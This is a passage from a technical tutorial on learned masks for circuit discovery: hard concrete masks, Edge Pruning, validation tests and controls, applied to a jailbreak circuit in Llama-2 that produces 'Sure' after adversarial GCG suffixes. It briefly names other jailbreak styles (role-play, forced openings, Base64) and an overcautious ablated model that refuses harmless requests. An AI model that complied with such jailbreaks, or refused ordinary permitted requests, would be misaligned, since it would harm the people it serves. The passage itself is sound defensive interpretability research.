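$$U_i\sim\text{Uniform}(0,1)$$

$$S_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta_i+\varepsilon_i}{\beta}\right),\qquad \varepsilon_i=\log\frac{U_i}{1-U_i}$$

$$Z_i=\min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,S_i-0.1)\bigr)$$

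Here $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The logarithm turns $U_i$ into noise, $\varepsilon_i$, that can take any real value, and $\theta_i$ shifts this noise up or down. The temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the result concentrates near 0 and 1.

$S_i$ comes close to 0 and 1 but never reaches them. The last line therefore stretches the range from (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1.1), then sets values below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1.

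For an example, take $\beta=2/3$, the value that Louizos and colleagues used in all their experiments. $Z_i$ is exactly 0 when $S_i$ is at most 1/12, because $1.2/12-0.1=0$. This happens when

$$\log\frac{U_i}{1-U_i}\le-\beta\log 11-\theta_i\approx-1.60-\theta_i$$

At $\theta_i=0$, $U_i$ has to fall below $\sigma(-1.60)$, which has a probability of about 0.17. By symmetry, the entry is exactly 1 equally often. Other values of $\theta_i$ work the same way:

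| $\theta$ | Exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| −3 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| −6 | 0.99 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |

At $\theta=-3$, the entry is non-zero with probability about 0.20, so the edge still takes part in roughly one run in five.

A lower temperature imitates a true switch more closely. At $\beta=0.1$ and $\theta=0$, 88% of the draws would be exactly 0 or 1, compared with 34% at $\beta=2/3$. But only draws between 0 and 1 provide a gradient for updating $\theta$, and at a temperature of zero there are no such draws.

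For the same reason, an edge that training has pushed far down seldom comes back, even if it was dropped early by mistake. When an entry is exactly 0, a slightly different $\theta$ would still have given 0, so the model's output has no influence on $\theta$ on that step. At $\theta=-6$ this happens on about 99 steps in 100, while the penalty on circuit size keeps pushing $\theta$ down at every step.

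### Objective and penalty

Training minimizes the sum of a task loss and a penalty. In the version for circuits, the task loss is the KL divergence between the full model $G$ and the masked model $H_Z$, averaged over the prompts in the dataset $D$ and over the random draws:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbb{E}_U\Bigl[D_{KL}\bigl(G(x)\,\|\,H_Z(x)\bigr)\Bigr]+\lambda R(\theta)$$

The penalty $R$ is the average probability that an entry is non-zero. With $d$ edges,

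$$R(\theta)=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma\!\left(\theta_i-\beta\log\frac{0.1}{1.1}\right)$$

which at $\beta=2/3$ is the average of $\sigma(\theta_i+1.60)$. No sampling is needed for this part, because the formula gives the probability directly. The number $\lambda$, the penalty strength, sets how much a smaller circuit is worth relative to a closer match.

Cao and colleagues trained their mask to match the correct labels. A mask trained this way can produce a subnetwork that does better than the full model, as Kumon and Yanaka (2025) show in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*. They trained a small model to translate English into Japanese, using sentences in which phrases like "on the table" described only the direct object. The model got none right on new sentences where such phrases described the subject. They then trained a mask on some of the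 new sentences and tested it on others, and the resulting subnetwork got an average of 57% right over three runs. They take this as evidence that the model had partly learned a solution without using it, but training the mask may also have supplied part of the solution. Either way, the subnetwork doesn't explain the full model's outputs, because those outputs were wrong.

The loss printed in the Llama-2 study also rewards the right label, here "Sure", but Mehrbod and colleagues trained their masks with KL divergence, mainly because they found it easier to optimize. Every prompt in the study leads to the same first word, so even with KL divergence, a subnetwork that outputs "Sure" regardless of the prompt could score almost as well as one that responds to the suffix. A constant answer would fail on the John-and-Mary task because the right name varies.

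The penalty sets a price for each edge. With a strength of 1 averaged over 1,592,881 edges, switching one edge fully off saves

$$\frac{1}{1{,}592{,}881}\approx0.0000006$$

so the edge stays only if it lowers the average KL divergence by more than that. This is a very small amount to detect while thousands of other edges are switching on and off at random, and for edges near the threshold the outcome depends partly on chance.

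The penalty per unit also depends on how many units there are. In a mask over Llama-2's 1,056 heads and MLP layers, the same strength of 1 would give each unit a penalty of about 0.0009, or 1,500 times as much. A strength that works for one model or kind of unit is therefore a poor guide to what will work for another. Researchers also need to state whether they average the penalty, as Cao and colleagues do, or sum it, as Louizos and colleagues do. If the penalty were summed, a strength of 1 would require each edge to lower the KL divergence by 1 to be kept, and almost none would be.

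### From initialization to rounding

The following procedure uses the settings that Cao and colleagues chose for BERT, with the KL divergence in place of their labels.

1. Freeze the model's weights. Run the full model on all the prompts and store its next-token probabilities at the target positions.
2. Give every edge a starting value of $\theta$, high enough that most edges are on.
3. Take a batch of prompts, draw a new $U_i$ for each edge, and compute the mask $Z$.
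4. Run the model with this mask, blending each edge's normal value with its replacement value.
5. Compute the KL divergence from the stored probabilities and add $\lambda R(\theta)$.
6. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to every $\theta_i$ and update them with Adam, a standard version of gradient descent. The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, rises to 0.2 over the first 10% of the data.
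7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for 30 passes through the data. Keep $\lambda$ at 0 for the first quarter of training, raise it steadily to its maximum over the next half, and hold it there for the last quarter.
8. Remove the noise by computing a fixed value for each edge, $\hat z_i=\min(1,\max(0,\,1.2\,\sigma(\theta_i)-0.1))$.
9. Round each $\hat z_i$ to 0 or 1, and run the rounded circuit on prompts that played no part in the training.

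The starting value in step 2 matters more when there are many edges. At $\theta=3$, each edge is missing from only 1% of runs, but for Llama-2 that means about 16,000 edges are missing from each run, and another 19% of edges are only partly on. At $\theta=0$, about 270,000 edges would be missing from the first run, and the output might barely resemble the full model's.

A learning rate of 0.2 is 4,000 times the rate that Cao and colleagues used for their classification head. The numbers in the mask have to change more than ordinary weights do. Adam typically changes a number by up to about the learning rate at each step, so an edge's $\theta$ takes at least about 30 steps to go from 3 to -3.

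Cao and colleagues introduced the delayed penalty in step 7 to improve the search. The delay lets the task loss raise $\theta$ for the important edges before the penalty starts to lower $\theta$ for all edges, which helps because edges that turn off early rarely turn back on. Conmy and colleagues kept the learning rate constant during training.

Step 8 is necessary because the random mask is different on every run, and a circuit has to be a single set of edges. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the same method for shrinking networks, with new noise at every training step and a fixed estimate for testing. With the limits of −0.1 and 1.1, the fixed value is exactly 0 when $\theta$ is below about −2.4, exactly 1 when it is above about 2.4, and between 0 and 1 otherwise.

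### Setting the size of the circuit

The penalty strength affects the circuit's size only indirectly. Researchers can't tell in advance what share of the edges a given strength will leave on, so they usually train several masks with different strengths. Conmy and colleagues tried 32 strengths between 0.01 and 250 and recorded the size of each circuit. When Cao and colleagues wanted small subnetworks, they tried strengths of 1, 5, 25 and 125 and kept the largest strength that met their accuracy limit.

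Another way is to train one mask, rank the edges, and keep as many as the researcher wants. AutoCircuit's *Subnetwork probing* page describes its function's output as such a ranking, ordered by the absolute value of each edge's score. This takes only one training run, but cutting the ranking can produce a circuit that was never tested during training. If a mask was trained to work with 5% of the edges, the top 0.05% worked during training only alongside the rest of that 5%, and may depend on edges that the cut removes.

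The library also offers a slower method that avoids part of this problem. It searches separately for circuits of several sizes and scores each edge by the size of the smallest circuit that contains it, according to AutoCircuit's *Circuit probing* page. Mehrbod and colleagues measured faithfulness at many sizes and found a low KL divergence with fewer than 10% of the edges, but they don't say whether they trained a new mask for each size or took different numbers of top edges from a single ranking.

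### The straight-through estimator

Some researchers prefer a mask that is strictly on or off during training as well. On the forward pass, when the model computes its output, an edge is fully on if its $\theta$ is above zero and fully off otherwise. On the backward pass, the program ignores this jump and computes the gradient as if the mask entry rose and fell with $\theta$. This substitution is called the straight-through estimator. SafeSeek uses it in a later method that learns masks for safety-related behaviours.

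Its main advantage is that every edge is either fully on or fully off whenever the model runs. No fractional values need rounding at the end, so the training loss is the loss of the circuit itself. Edges that are off still receive a gradient, because the program computes how the loss would change if they were turned up slightly.

The disadvantage is that the gradient is biased, as Louizos and colleagues note. It describes the effect of a small change to an edge, but the mask can only switch the edge fully on or off. Suppose that the loss is 0.25 with an edge fully on, would fall to 0 with the edge at three quarters of its strength, and is 2.25 with the edge off. With the edge on, gradient descent lowers $\theta$ until the edge switches off and the loss jumps to 2.25. It then raises $\theta$ until the edge switches on again. The edge can keep switching like this, even though the loss is much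 lower with it on.

Unlike the straight-through estimator, the hard concrete mask gives a gradient that is correct on average for the random mask used in training. But that random mask often leaves components partly masked, which never happens in the final circuit. Researchers using the hard concrete mask therefore have to check how rounding it changes the results, while those using the straight-through estimator have to check that the mask has stopped changing.

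### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, also train hard concrete masks over edges to match the full model's probabilities, with values from another prompt as replacements. Their main change is to set a target for the size of the circuit instead of a fixed penalty strength. If $s$ is the share of edges that the mask has switched off and $t$ is the target share, they replace the penalty with

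$$\lambda_1(t-s)+\lambda_2(t-s)^2$$

They also train $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, but to raise the loss. While the mask has too many edges on, the two numbers grow and the pressure to remove edges increases. Once enough edges have been removed, the pressure eases. The target share of removed edges starts at 0 and rises steadily for most of the training, which has a similar effect to the gradual penalty of Cao and colleagues. Runs usually end slightly short of the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues often set it above 1, which is impossible to reach but maintains the pressure.

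Masks over edges alone tended to keep too many edges. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore added a second set of entries, one for each component, and multiplied each edge's entry by the entry of its source component. Setting a component's entry to zero then removes all of its outgoing edges. In Llama-2-7B, a head in the first layer has 3,009 outgoing edges, and a mask over edges alone would have to lower a separate entry for each one to remove the head.

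They also replaced the fixed rounding threshold of 0.5. They averaged all the mask entries to get the share of edges to keep, then searched for the threshold that kept exactly that share. This threshold was usually between 0.2 and 0.8.

On GPT-2 Small, a run typically took about 45 minutes on one GPU, the kind of processor used to train neural networks. The largest model tested was CodeLlama-13B, a programming model from Meta with 13 billion weights and 3,872,820 edges in its graph. Its task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True". Each run used 32 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs for about 35 hours, or some 1,100 GPU-hours. Memory accounts for part of this demand for hardware, since every component needs its own mixture of all the earlier outputs.

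Given only an instruction, the full model was right 82% of the time and a circuit of 1,041 edges was right 79.25%. With three worked examples in the prompt, the full model reached 89.25% and a circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87.25%. Each circuit contains less than 0.04% of the model's edges. They share 653 edges, far more than chance would produce.

Model size is therefore no obstacle to training a mask over edges, if the researcher can afford the compute. The small circuits are less informative about jailbreaks, because the Boolean expressions have only two possible answers, come from a program that can generate thousands of them, and allow closely matched replacement prompts. Mehrbod and colleagues had 100 training prompts with suffixes that are hard to match, and their main circuits had about 80,000 edges. They also ablated with zeros, which may account for part of the difference in circuit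 size.

Published settings for training masks vary a great deal:

| Source | Units | Learning rate | Length of training | Control of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | BERT's weights, singly or in groups | 0.2 | 30 passes | Penalty strength from 1 to 125 |
| Kumon and Yanaka | A small translation model's weights | 0.0005 | 300 passes | Penalty |
| AutoCircuit (defaults) | Edges | 0.1 | 20 passes | Penalty strength 10 |
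| Bhaskar and colleagues, GPT-2 Small | Edges and components | 0.8 | 3,000 steps of 32 prompts | Target share |
| Bhaskar and colleagues, CodeLlama-13B | Edges and components | 0.8 | 6,000 steps of one prompt | Target share |

Mehrbod and colleagues used AutoCircuit but don't report their learning rate, penalty strength, temperature or training length, so other researchers can't repeat the search exactly. If they kept the default of 20 passes, the model processed 2,000 prompts to set almost 1.6 million mask entries. By comparison, BERT processed more than 370,000 sentences for part-of-speech tagging.

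### Signs of failed training

The quickest way to check whether training succeeded is to plot a histogram of the noise-free values $\hat z_i$. After successful training, nearly all of them are at 0 or 1. A large group in the middle can mean that those values haven't settled yet, perhaps because training was too short or the penalty too weak. It can also mean that the masked model works better with some edges partly on than with those edges fully on or off. In that case more training won't help, because the behaviour depends on partly active edges, and a circuit can only include or exclude each edge.

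A mask can also end with most of its entries at 1. In the subnetworks that Kumon and Yanaka found, roughly 50–70% of the weights in most layers were still on. This was acceptable because they wanted to know whether the model contained a better solution, but a mask this dense does little to narrow down where the solution is.

The researcher next compares the KL divergence just before and just after rounding. Rounding can remove many small contributions at once, and 100,000 edges at 0.05 contribute as much in total as 5,000 edges fully on. If the divergence jumps, the low value before rounding described the blended model, not the circuit. Moving the threshold may help when many values lie just below 0.5. Otherwise the researcher has to train for longer, lower the temperature, or accept a larger circuit.

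Too heavy a penalty makes the behaviour itself collapse. The scores that Cao and colleagues report for trained BERT show this happening at different points for different tasks:

| Penalty strength | Parts of speech | Dependency parsing | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.39 | 86.86 | 87.94 |
| 5 | 92.41 | 85.99 | 84.48 |
| 25 | 90.66 | 83.12 | 72.26 |
| 125 | 84.86 | 74.49 | 50.67 |

At a sparsity penalty strength of 25, part-of-speech tagging loses less than three points and named-entity recognition loses almost sixteen. At 125, the subnetwork scores below the MLP probe on all three tasks, and Cao and colleagues conclude that this setting seems to make the subnetwork too sparse.

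In a jailbreak search, the extreme case is an empty circuit, where every edge in Llama-2 is set to zero. Nothing reaches the output, so the model gives all of its 32,000 tokens the same probability. If the full model gives "Sure" a probability of 90%, the KL divergence of the empty circuit is between 9 and 10. With a penalty strength of 1, emptying the circuit lowers the penalty by only 1, so the total loss rises. With a strength of 25, it lowers the penalty by 25, and the empty circuit has a lower total loss than the full model. A good small circuit would have a lower loss than both, but a search that removes too many edges at once may never find it, because edges at exactly 0 get no training signal that could restore them. When this happens, the circuit size drops suddenly while the KL divergence jumps and then stays flat. A weaker penalty, or one that increases more slowly, is usually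 the first thing to try.

None of these checks would reveal a mask that fits only its training prompts. To detect this, the researcher has to track KL divergence on a second set of prompts and see whether it rises while the divergence on the training prompts keeps falling. AutoCircuit can plot both during training. Bhaskar and colleagues divided their data into training, validation and test sets, and they remark that in earlier circuit searches, researchers usually evaluated on the same examples they had used to find the circuit.

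Even a search that passes every check can find a different circuit when it is run again. Bhaskar and colleagues trained 12 masks for each of three tasks on GPT-2 Small, changing only the random seed. The circuits were almost equal in size and KL divergence, but for most pairs, only 50–70% of the edges found in either circuit were in both. The researchers suggest that some edges are vital and others interchangeable. Studies should therefore vary the seed as well as the prompts before naming particular heads or edges as part of a jailbreak.

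## Checking that the subnetwork does what is claimed

A finished mask shows that some set of edges can reproduce "Sure" on the training prompts. Researchers usually also want to claim that the model relies on those edges, that no important ones are missing, or that the edges are specific to jailbreaks. Each claim needs its own test, because a circuit can pass some tests and fail others.

### Faithfulness on new prompts

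Researchers should measure faithfulness on prompts not used in training. Conmy and colleagues plotted the KL divergence on such prompts against the number of edges, which shows how much less faithful the circuit becomes as it shrinks. The plot should also include the empty circuit, because a divergence of 1 is hard to interpret without knowing that removing everything gives 9 or 10.

The number of test prompts limits what the result can show. The Llama-2 study used 50. At the usual 95% confidence level, a circuit that produced "Sure" on all 50 could still fail on almost 6% of similar prompts. If it succeeded on 45, its true success rate could be from about 79% to 96%.

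A circuit that outputs "Sure" whatever the prompt would pass a test that used only successful jailbreaks. Researchers therefore also need to run the circuit on the same requests without the suffixes. If the circuit responds to the suffix, the probability of "Sure" should drop, as it does in the full model.

Scores for single prompts can mislead when they are ratios. Wu and colleagues measure how much a change of prompt shifts the full model's preference between two answers ($Q_G$) and how much it shifts the circuit's ($Q_C$), and define unfaithfulness as

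$$U=\left|1-\frac{Q_C}{Q_G}\right|$$

If adding a suffix raises the full model's preference for "Sure" by 4 and the circuit's by 3.5, $U$ is 0.5/4 = 0.125. If another suffix raises them by 0.1 and 0.6, the circuit is again off by 0.5, but $U$ is 0.5/0.1 = 5. Wu and colleagues argue that extremely poor scores often come from this division and don't mean that the circuit has failed. Reporting the absolute difference next to the ratio avoids the problem.

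### Two heads that can each produce "Sure"

A small example shows why a faithful circuit may not be necessary. Suppose that attention heads A and B both detect the suffix, and that each then outputs 1. A later MLP layer adds the two outputs and caps the sum at 1:

$$s=\min(1,\,a+b)$$

When $s=1$, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 90%. When $s=0$, it gives "Sure" 2% and puts the rest on the first word of a refusal. Ablating both heads therefore produces a KL divergence of

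$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.02}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.98}\approx3.2$$

With a penalty strength of 1 averaged over the two heads, each head costs 0.5:

| Heads left on | KL divergence | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |

Training should settle on one head, depending on random noise or the starting values. If it keeps A, the circuit matches the full model perfectly. But when the researcher ablates A from the full model to test whether the model needs it, B still supplies the signal and "Sure" stays at 90%. Another run could keep B, producing an equally good circuit that has nothing in common with the first.

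Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with two heads arranged like this. Subnetwork probing kept one head, along with several unnecessary nodes. ACDC also kept only one head, and a third method, which ranks heads by gradients, kept neither.

The reverse can happen when the model needs both heads, perhaps because one carries the harmful request and the other the suffix. Ablating either head then stops the model from producing "Sure", so a circuit with only one of them passes the necessity test even though it can't produce "Sure" by itself. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement an AND gate and the previous one an OR gate. The smallest faithful circuit includes every edge into an AND gate but only one edge into each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour includes every edge into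 an OR gate but only one edge into each AND gate.

Researchers use "completeness" for two different tests. In the stricter one, they remove some of the circuit's units from both the circuit and the full model, and check that the two still agree, whichever units are removed. The circuit with only head A fails, because removing A leaves the circuit empty while the full model still outputs "Sure". A circuit of $n$ units has $2^n$ subsets, so researchers can test only a sample. Chen and colleagues instead remove the whole circuit and measure how much the model's output changes, which is the same as testing necessity.

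To test minimality, researchers remove one unit at a time from the circuit and look for units that make no difference. No circuit in the two-head example passes all four tests:

| Circuit | Faithful | Necessary | Complete (strict test) | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| B only | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each head looks unnecessary on its own in the third circuit, although removing both would destroy the behaviour. Training a mask for faithfulness and small size will favour the circuits in the first two rows. Those circuits are a poor basis for a defence, because blocking head A would leave the jailbreak working through head B.

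Restoring information can reveal both heads, because inserting either A's or B's output from the successful jailbreak into a run of a refused request makes "Sure" appear. Chen and colleagues therefore added a second KL term to the training loss to reward circuits that pass this kind of test. On three standard tasks in GPT-2 Small, ablating the resulting circuits did more damage than ablating ordinary circuits of the same size, while faithfulness stayed about the same. The Llama-2 study ablated with zeros and had no refused run to insert values into, so this test would have required contrast prompts.

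In real models, the second head may do nothing until someone ablates the first. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier evidence of such backup heads, which contribute more when important heads are ablated. It also cites work on Llama-2-7B that found several pathways writing the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning. If B is only a backup, A produces "Sure" in normal use even though ablating it changes nothing. So the model may still be using a circuit that fails the necessity test. It can therefore help to train several masks and ablate their circuits together. If the behaviour disappears only then, the circuits were probably compensating for each other.

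### Stability and uniqueness

Researchers can also repeat the search with a new seed or new prompts and compare the resulting edges. The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one. This should be compared with the similarity expected by chance, which rises with circuit size. Two random circuits that each contain 5% of a model's edges have a similarity of about 0.03, while two that each contain half of them have a similarity of 0.33.

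*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured stability by drawing 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repetition, and searching for a circuit again on each. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the similarity between circuits was 0.56, and the circuits disagreed with the full model's answer 44% of the time. Two Llama models with a billion weights gave less stable circuits than GPT-2 Small. The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if the average similarity is at least 0.8 over at least 100 such datasets.

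These experiments used gradient scores, but learned masks probably wouldn't do much better. The Edge Pruning masks on GPT-2 Small mostly had similarities between 0.5 and 0.7 when only the seed changed. Checking 100 datasets with learned masks also takes a lot of compute, about 75 GPU-hours on GPT-2 Small and 110,000 on CodeLlama-13B at the speeds Bhaskar and colleagues reported.

Low similarity has two possible causes. The search may be noisy, in which case more prompts or longer training should make the circuits more similar. Or the model may contain several circuits that do the job equally well, as in the two-head example, in which case no amount of data will single one out. The paper on statistical estimation calls the second problem non-identifiability and warns that instability alone doesn't prove it.

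Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that redundancy matters for learned masks. They ran each search with 30 seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the John-and-Mary task, adding the restoring term reduced this number by about 90 for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for gradient-based edge attribution patching (EAP). These reductions don't show how much disagreement remained.

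By their analysis, EAP misses both inputs of an OR gate, so its circuits can agree closely while leaving out the same edges every time. The same caution applies to the stable results in *Certified Circuits*. Its procedure had an average similarity of 0.973 over 40 seeds and 100 image classes, but the experiment used image classifiers rather than language models, and a search that always kept head A would score even higher without ever finding head B.

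*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts how many circuits can explain one behaviour in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be read as a sequence of logic gates in 536 different ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations of the network.

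Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat, since circuits that differ by a single edge are counted separately. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments.

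*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a condition under which two circuits with few edges in common both preserve a transformer's answers. Suppose that the right answer's logit exceeds every other by at least $\gamma$, and that swapping one set of edges for another changes each logit by less than $\gamma/2$. The gap then shrinks by less than $\gamma$, so the answer stays the same. The proof relies on a linear approximation of the model and assumes that two such sets exist, so experiments are needed to determine whether they exist for jailbreaks.

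Méloux and colleagues note that a unique explanation may not matter if the goal is to predict or control the model. A circuit that can be used to detect jailbreaks reliably would be useful even if other circuits would work as well. But a researcher who says that Llama-2 complies because of a particular head is making a stronger claim, and needs to rule out the alternatives.

### Damage to other abilities

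Ablating a circuit can stop a jailbreak simply by breaking the model. In the Llama-2 study, the model produced nonsense when the circuit stayed ablated for a whole answer. Researchers should test the ablated model on tasks unrelated to jailbreaks, such as arithmetic, factual questions and ordinary conversation.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* suggests that side effects will be common when the units are large. It found that circuits made of whole components overlapped even for unrelated tasks, such as addition and a benchmark of science questions, while circuits made of neurons were specific to their task. It didn't include edges, the units in the Llama-2 study, in this comparison. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 Medium reuses 78% of the heads in its John-and-Mary circuit to answer questions about coloured objects. If unrelated tasks share components too, some of these heads may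 be ones that the model needs for almost everything, rather than parts of an algorithm that the two tasks share.

Good results on other tasks make general damage a less likely explanation for the change, but they don't prove that the circuit carries the jailbreak.

### Fitting a network that has no circuit

The reset-network test checks whether the search can find a circuit where there is none. Conmy and colleagues used a small transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Its task was induction, or continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the next token should be "ley". They scrambled the model by shuffling the query, key and value weights in each layer, which destroyed what the heads had learned but preserved general properties such as the average size of their activations. They then searched the scrambled network for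 a circuit that would reproduce the original network's output.

Subnetwork probing did much better on the trained network, but it could also fit the scrambled one, especially with zeros.

This can happen because some heads in a scrambled network will raise the probability of the right token by accident, and others will lower it. A mask can keep the heads that raise it and drop the rest, and the result looks like a circuit even though the scrambled network can't do the task.

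The Llama-2 search seems more exposed to this problem. Its mask has almost 1.6 million entries, it ablates with zeros, and its target is the same word for every prompt. Induction requires a different token each time, which is much harder to produce by accident. Researchers could shuffle Llama-2's weights, train a mask on the shuffled model to match the original model's output, and compare the two KL divergences at the same circuit size. If the shuffled model's divergence were nearly as low, the original result would be little evidence of how Llama-2 works. A clear gap would show that the search uses something the model has learned, but not that it has found the right edges.

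### Formal tests of six published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned several of these checks into statistical tests. They applied them to two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs and four that researchers had found in trained models. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. The test allows between 40% and 60%.
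- Independence: after the researcher removes the circuit, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that the researcher has added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
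| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| John and Mary | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test, the later-year and John-and-Mary circuits, are the only ones from GPT-2 Small. The other trained models are toy transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the later-year circuit and a fifth of those in the John-and-Mary circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

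The equivalence test counts only whether the circuit or the full model did better on each prompt, not by how much. A circuit that is very slightly worse on every prompt therefore fails, while one that is far too strong on half of the prompts and far too weak on the rest can pass. A circuit also passes the equivalence and independence tests when there isn't enough evidence against it. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit passes for this reason, but it could happen often with only 50 jailbreak prompts.

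The minimality test would be slow on a large circuit. Removing the edges of the 5% Llama-2 circuit one at a time, and testing each removal on 50 prompts, would take about four million runs of the model.

Shi and colleagues also devised two easier tests, which compare a circuit with 100 random ones. To pass, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of them, which is enough to conclude, at a significance level of 0.05, that it is better than at least 90% of random circuits. They built the random circuits from complete paths between input and output, since randomly chosen edges might not connect the two.

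The GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the two circuits from toy transformers were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. The published circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, even though most fall short of the ideal.

The results of the necessity tests depended on what removing a circuit was compared with. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random edges from the rest of the model. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, removing the Python circuit no longer did clearly more damage. When Shi and colleagues replaced values with those from another prompt, replacing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than replacing the entire model. This may be because replacing everything produces the answer to the other prompt, while replacing only the circuit leaves a mixture of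 two runs. This effect didn't occur when they used zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to evaluate it.

### Controls for a jailbreak circuit

The most basic control is a comparison with random subnetworks. They should have the same number of edges as the jailbreak circuit, and preferably the same mix of edge types and layers, since 96% of Llama-2's edges run between heads. This is an easy test of faithfulness to pass, because a random 5% of the edges will probably not produce sensible output when everything else is replaced with zeros.

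Comparing the circuit with random edges is more informative when testing necessity. GCG tunes a suffix to the model it attacks, so almost any change to the model might stop the suffix from working. If ablating random edges also brings back refusals, the same result from ablating the circuit is little evidence that its edges in particular are necessary.

When researchers compare the jailbreak mask with one trained on harmless requests, they should also run each circuit on the other's prompts. If the harmless circuit also produces "Sure" after an adversarial suffix, the jailbreak circuit may contain nothing specific to jailbreaks. The overlap between the masks isn't enough to show this, because two different circuits may produce the same behavior.

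If ablating the circuit is claimed to restore refusals, researchers should also check that the ablated model still answers harmless prompts, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. The test should include harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, because a model that has become too cautious will refuse those first. Researchers should count compliant answers, coherent refusals and nonsense separately, since nonsense also lowers the attack success rate.

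The last control is to try attacks that played no part in the search, such as role-play, forced openings and Base64. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* gives reason to expect that the subnetwork will fail on some of them. It tested circuits with 5% of the edges on 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across four tasks and three models. Circuits found on one variant often failed on the other. For some versions of the John-and-Mary task, this happened in both directions in all three models. Wu and colleagues also looked at models trained to be sparse, which might have used one circuit for every phrasing, but found no strong evidence that sparsity solved the problem.

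Different jailbreaks probably vary more than these rewordings do. If Wei and colleagues are right that some attacks exploit conflicting objectives and others exploit gaps in safety training, there is little reason to expect both kinds to act through the same circuit. A circuit that works only on optimized suffixes could still correctly explain those suffixes, but a defence built on it would not stop the other attacks.

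## When to use subnetwork probing and when another search method

Nobody knows the true circuit of a jailbreak, so researchers can't directly check whether a search has found it. They can instead test search methods on tasks whose circuits they know because they worked them out by hand or compiled the model from a program. Subnetwork probing does fairly well on these tasks, but it is seldom the most accurate method, and its rank depends on details of the test.

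### ACDC and head importance scores

ACDC removes edges one at a time, working from the output back to the input:

1. Start with the full graph and choose a threshold $\tau$.
2. Take the component nearest the output. For each edge that enters it, replace the edge's value with its value on another prompt and run the model.
3. Drop the edge for good if this raises the KL divergence by less than $\tau$. Otherwise restore it.
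4. Move to the next component back, and repeat until every edge has had its turn.

With $G$ the full model, $H$ the graph so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ the graph without the edge, the test in step 3 is

$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}})-D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau$$

Working backwards from the output lets the search discard whole branches. Once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing that enters it can affect the output, so every edge into it also fails the test.

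ACDC's result depends on the order in which it tests edges. On one task, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits when they went through the heads of each layer in increasing order. ACDC is also slow. A search on GPT-2 Small took eight minutes when they didn't split heads into queries, keys and values, but some searches on the split graph took several hours. In Llama-2-7B, testing all 1,592,881 edges on 100 prompts would take about 159 million runs of the model.

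Michel, Levy and Neubig devised head importance scores in 2019 to decide which attention heads a model could do without. Conmy and colleagues extended the scores to other components and to replacement values from another prompt. For a component $C$ and a score $F$, such as a logit difference, its importance over $n$ prompts is

$$I_C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bigl(C(x_i)-C(x_i')\bigr)^{\top}\frac{\partial F(x_i)}{\partial C(x_i)}\right|$$

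The term in brackets is the change that ablation would make to the component's output, and the gradient is the rate at which the score changes with that output. The researcher ranks the components and keeps the top $k$. This method takes a few model runs instead of thousands, but it doesn't test any ablation directly.

### Accuracy on five known circuits

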